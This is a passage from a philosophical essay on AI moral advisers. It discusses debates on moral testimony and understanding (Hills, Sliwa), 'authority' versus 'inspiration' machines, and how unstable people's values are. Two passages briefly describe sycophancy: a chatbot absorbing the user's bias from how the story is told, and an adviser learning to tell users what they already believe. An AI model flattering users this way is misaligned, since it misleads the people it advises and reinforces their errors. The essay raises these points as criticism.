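- It can justify them with adequate reasons, which must be the reasons that actually led to the verdicts.
- It treats morally similar cases alike.
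- Its mistakes are reasonable ones.

The aim is for people to cooperate with the adviser. If they know how it responds to reasons, they can predict what it will say and take precautions against its errors. They should also be able to steer its advice within an acceptable range. A strict environmentalist and a devoted son could get different advice about the same flight, and both answers could be good. Telling either of them to stop phoning their mother because phones use electricity would fall outside that range.

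The difficulty is who sets the range of reasonable views. In slave-owning societies, respectable people accepted slavery. If "reasonable" means what people in a society accept, the adviser may again endorse slavery. If it means more than that, somebody has to decide which accepted views are unreasonable, which requires the kind of moral standard the proposal was supposed to avoid.

Snoswell and colleagues concede in a footnote that Rawls had a narrower idea of the reasonable and applied it specifically to politics. The difference matters because Rawls was asking how citizens who will never agree can live under the same laws, and cooperation is a sensible goal for them. But the traveller isn't making a law, and an answer everyone could live with may still be wrong about what this person owes their mother.

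Disagreement also doesn't show that there is no right answer. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, imagines experts disagreeing about whether Monet painted a particular painting. He either did or he didn't, even if its owner can't find out. Snoswell and colleagues could reply that researchers can't grade a test against an answer nobody can establish, and that ruling out plainly unreasonable answers requires less moral agreement than ranking the rest.

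That seems enough to defend the proposal as a way of testing advisers, as long as the testers admit that they use their own moral judgment to set the range. This is also the least developed part of the proposal. Snoswell and colleagues write that researchers have not yet studied it, though their survey counted some papers that assessed something similar.

### Taking an adviser's word for it

Suppose the adviser is right that the traveller should take the train, and the traveller does so only because the adviser said to, without knowing the reasons. Many philosophers think there is something wrong with relying on the adviser in this way. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls a moral claim that comes without reasons "pure moral testimony". Taking a friend's word that it is wrong to eat animals seems odd in a way that taking her word that they can suffer does not. This is puzzling because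 she may well know that eating them is wrong.

Hills's answer, which she developed in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), is that we should want moral understanding, which means grasping why something is right or wrong. She explains this grasp as a set of six abilities. A traveller who understands why they should take the train can:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why;
2. explain it in their own words;
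3. reach the conclusion when given the reasons;
4. do the same in a similar case, such as next winter, when the fares and the mother's health have changed;
5. give the right reasons when told the conclusion;
6. do that in a similar case too.

People acquire such abilities through practice, as they learn to swim, and an adviser can't pass them on by saying "take the train".

Understanding matters to Hills partly because it helps people judge new cases correctly, and also because she thinks an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because honesty is good for business. Hills adds one who gives it only because somebody told him to. His motives may be better, but his action still lacks moral worth, because he did not choose it for the reasons that make it right. *Becoming One's Own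 Moral Compass* quotes a 2009 description of a virtuous person as "her own moral compass", whereas other people merely have access to one, as someone with a reliable adviser on their phone would.

Hills accepts that some people should defer to others' moral judgments. In an example she takes from the philosopher Karen Jones, Peter sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. He should believe the women who tell him that a man is sexist, even when he can't see why. Hills thinks trusting moral testimony is usually less than ideal, but that some people would do worse by trusting themselves.

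Sliwa defends moral testimony more generally by pointing out how ordinary it is. A couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the groom's richer parents to pay a larger share. They would benefit if it were, so they distrust their own judgment and ask a friend. Hills would distinguish advice, which one weighs for oneself, from testimony, which one simply believes. Sliwa replies that this couple may do better not to weigh the friend's answer further, since that would give them a chance to talk themselves out of it. People also defer because someone else is better at noticing unfairness, a skill that, like reading X-rays, may take practice on many cases.

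Sliwa thinks the disturbing examples of moral testimony have other explanations. In one, a man sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether saving the child is worth ruining his new suit. Sliwa finds the man's ignorance alarming, but thinks phoning is a good idea given that ignorance. In an example from Hills, Eleanor decides that eating meat is wrong because a trustworthy friend says so. Sliwa thinks this example is disturbing because the question is controversial, and another equally sensible friend might have told Eleanor the opposite.

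This defence gives only limited support to artificial advisers. Asking someone else corrects for bias only if that person doesn't share it, and a sycophantic chatbot can pick up the user's bias from how the user tells the story. The point about controversy also rules out deferring on many of the questions people most want help with. If a model's answer changes with the wording of the question, its users are in Eleanor's position, except that the result depends on how they asked, not whom they asked.

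Still, Sliwa seems right that deferring isn't a fault in itself. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post replying to Hills, grants that testimony gives people knowledge without understanding, but points out that this doesn't show they would understand more by ignoring it. A traveller who rejects correct advice to think for themselves, and then gets the answer wrong, has neither knowledge nor understanding. Lillehammer (2014), in *Moral testimony, moral virtue and the value of autonomy*, goes further and denies that moral testimony raises any distinctive puzzle.

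Others accept that understanding matters but disagree about what it is. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that Hills's account of understanding as a set of abilities leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. If so, even an adviser that explains everything well leaves out what people learn from experience. Someone who has sat with a dying parent, for example, may understand the value of a visit in a way that no explanation conveys.

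### Advisers that inspire

*Rage Against the Authority Machines* largely agrees with Hills and considers what that implies for design. Landes and colleagues compare two ways of letting someone know that it is raining. You can tell them, so that they rely on you, or point at the window, so that they rely on their own eyes. Similarly, an "authority machine" tells its users what to do and is meant to be taken at its word, while an "inspiration machine" gets them to see something for themselves.

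Landes and colleagues prefer the second kind for three reasons. First, as Hills points out, people have to put the reasons together for themselves to understand them. Second, a community works out its moral views collectively, so people who only adopt others' answers leave that work to others and won't notice when the authority is mistaken. Third, virtue takes practice. They also worry about moral deskilling, the loss of moral skills through disuse. Similarly, drivers who follow a navigation app are slower to learn their way around.

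Which kind of machine an adviser is depends on whether the user treats its output as something to think about, not on how the output is phrased. "Are you sure you want to order steak?" can work as a command, while a flat statement that ordering steak is right because it will give you the most pleasure can make you notice how poor that reason is. The proposal's weak point is that designers control the text but not the user's attitude. In later experiments that Landes helped to run, a recommendation without supporting reasons influenced people nearly as much as one with plausible reasons.

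Users can learn from an inspiration machine even when it is wrong, but they need some reason to think its suggestions are worth their time. In another version of the story about the biologist and her joking colleague, she laughs off his question about her statistics, but has good reason to check them when a colleague trained in statistics asks the same question. If the machine seems too credible, though, users may stop checking its suggestions and just obey them.

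Landes and colleagues measure success by whether users acquire better moral motives, so right actions done out of obedience don't count. The traveller's mother might disagree with that measure, because she benefits from the visit whatever the traveller's motive. When someone has to decide tonight, a correct answer they don't fully understand could be more useful than an excellent question. An adviser can also explain its recommendations, which at least lets the user check them.

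### What people do with the advice

Liu and colleagues published their paper a few months before ChatGPT's release, mainly in response to Giubilini and Savulescu. They argue that building an adviser around a user's stated principles rests on a mistaken view of where people's values come from and how people respond to advice.

Liu and colleagues draw on a theory that two systems in the brain compete to control judgment. One attaches learned values directly to actions, so that lying simply feels bad. The other estimates an action's consequences. The balance between them shifts with incentives, experience and the difficulty of the task, so the same person can judge the same case differently on different days. Liu and colleagues conclude that people are never free of bias, so there is never a good moment to record their "true" values. Events also change those values, as watching the video of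 George Floyd's murder did for many people. The researchers consider much of this flexibility useful because people need to respond to new situations.

The kidney studies partly support the objection that people's moral judgments change. Participants often reversed their answers on divisive pairs of patients but almost never on easy ones, so some of their judgments were stable enough to predict, at least on one narrow question in one setting. The objection is strongest against an adviser that stores a profile and applies it for years. Liu and colleagues thought that an adviser able to follow a person's changing priorities in every situation might amount to artificial general intelligence. But a chatbot can ask people what matters to them when they seek advice, which is much easier.

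They illustrate responses to advice with a case from Jean-Paul Sartre that resembles the traveller's. A young man is torn between going to war for a cause and staying with his mother, who lives only for him. If he consults a priest, he already has some idea of what that priest will say, so he partly chooses his answer when he chooses his adviser. People who consult a chatbot can do much the same by choosing how to describe their problem.

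Liu and colleagues raise an ancient difficulty, the problem of the criterion. To tell good moral advice from bad, you must already know what good advice is, and if you know that, you hardly need the adviser. This is a serious problem when the adviser gives only a verdict, because "take the train" leaves the traveller nothing to check. It is less serious when the adviser also gives reasons, since people can often recognise a good point that they would never have thought of. Snoswell and colleagues also rely on answers being easier to check than to produce in their plans for training models.

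Recognition can also fail, because people tend to accept claims that suit them and attack those that don't. Liu and colleagues predicted that users would follow advice they liked and reject the rest, so the adviser would only reinforce their views. An adviser that learned from these reactions would increasingly tell users what they already believed. Liu and colleagues anticipated sycophancy well, but their prediction that people would reject unwelcome advice has done less well, because in several experiments people moved towards whatever advice they read. People may do so even when they say they are wary. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports four studies, with over 2,600 participants, in which people trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones.

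Liu and colleagues see a use for a narrower adviser that helps doctors with ethical dilemmas. Hospitals have trained ethicists and detailed records, and medicine has a widely taught framework of four principles: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. They suggest in the paper that such an adviser might be especially useful in emergencies. However, in slides partly based on the paper, Liu recommends using advisers in non-emergencies, in specific contexts, and to provide information. That seems safer, since a doctor in a hurry has little time to check the advice.

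### Which tasks need accurate prediction

How accurately an adviser has to predict people's judgments depends on what it is doing:

| Task | What it has to predict | Why accuracy matters, or doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Telling relatives what an unconscious patient would have chosen | that patient's choice | The patient can't correct a mistake |
| Recommending an option that fits the user's values | the user's priorities in this case | Errors matter, but the user can object |
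| Warning that a choice will offend or hurt others | the reactions of those people | A wrong forecast defeats the purpose |
| Asking for missing facts | roughly which answers would change the advice | A wasted question costs little |
| Pointing out that two of the user's judgments conflict | nothing about opinion | The user can check the conflict |
| Raising a neglected consideration | nothing about opinion | The user can decide whether it matters |

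An adviser can also be wrong far more often when it raises considerations than when it gives verdicts. Let *p* be the probability that a suggestion improves the decision, *V* the value of that improvement, and *c* the cost of thinking the suggestion over, including the risk that it misleads. The suggestion is worth making if

*pV* > *c*

If the decision is important and the suggestion takes only a minute to consider, *p* could be one in ten. But a verdict that was right one time in ten would be useless to someone who meant to follow it.

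Close agreement with people can make a model worse at raising considerations they overlook. If hardly anyone who hears the traveller's story thinks to ask whether the mother could make the journey instead, a model that perfectly reproduced the usual response would leave that question out.
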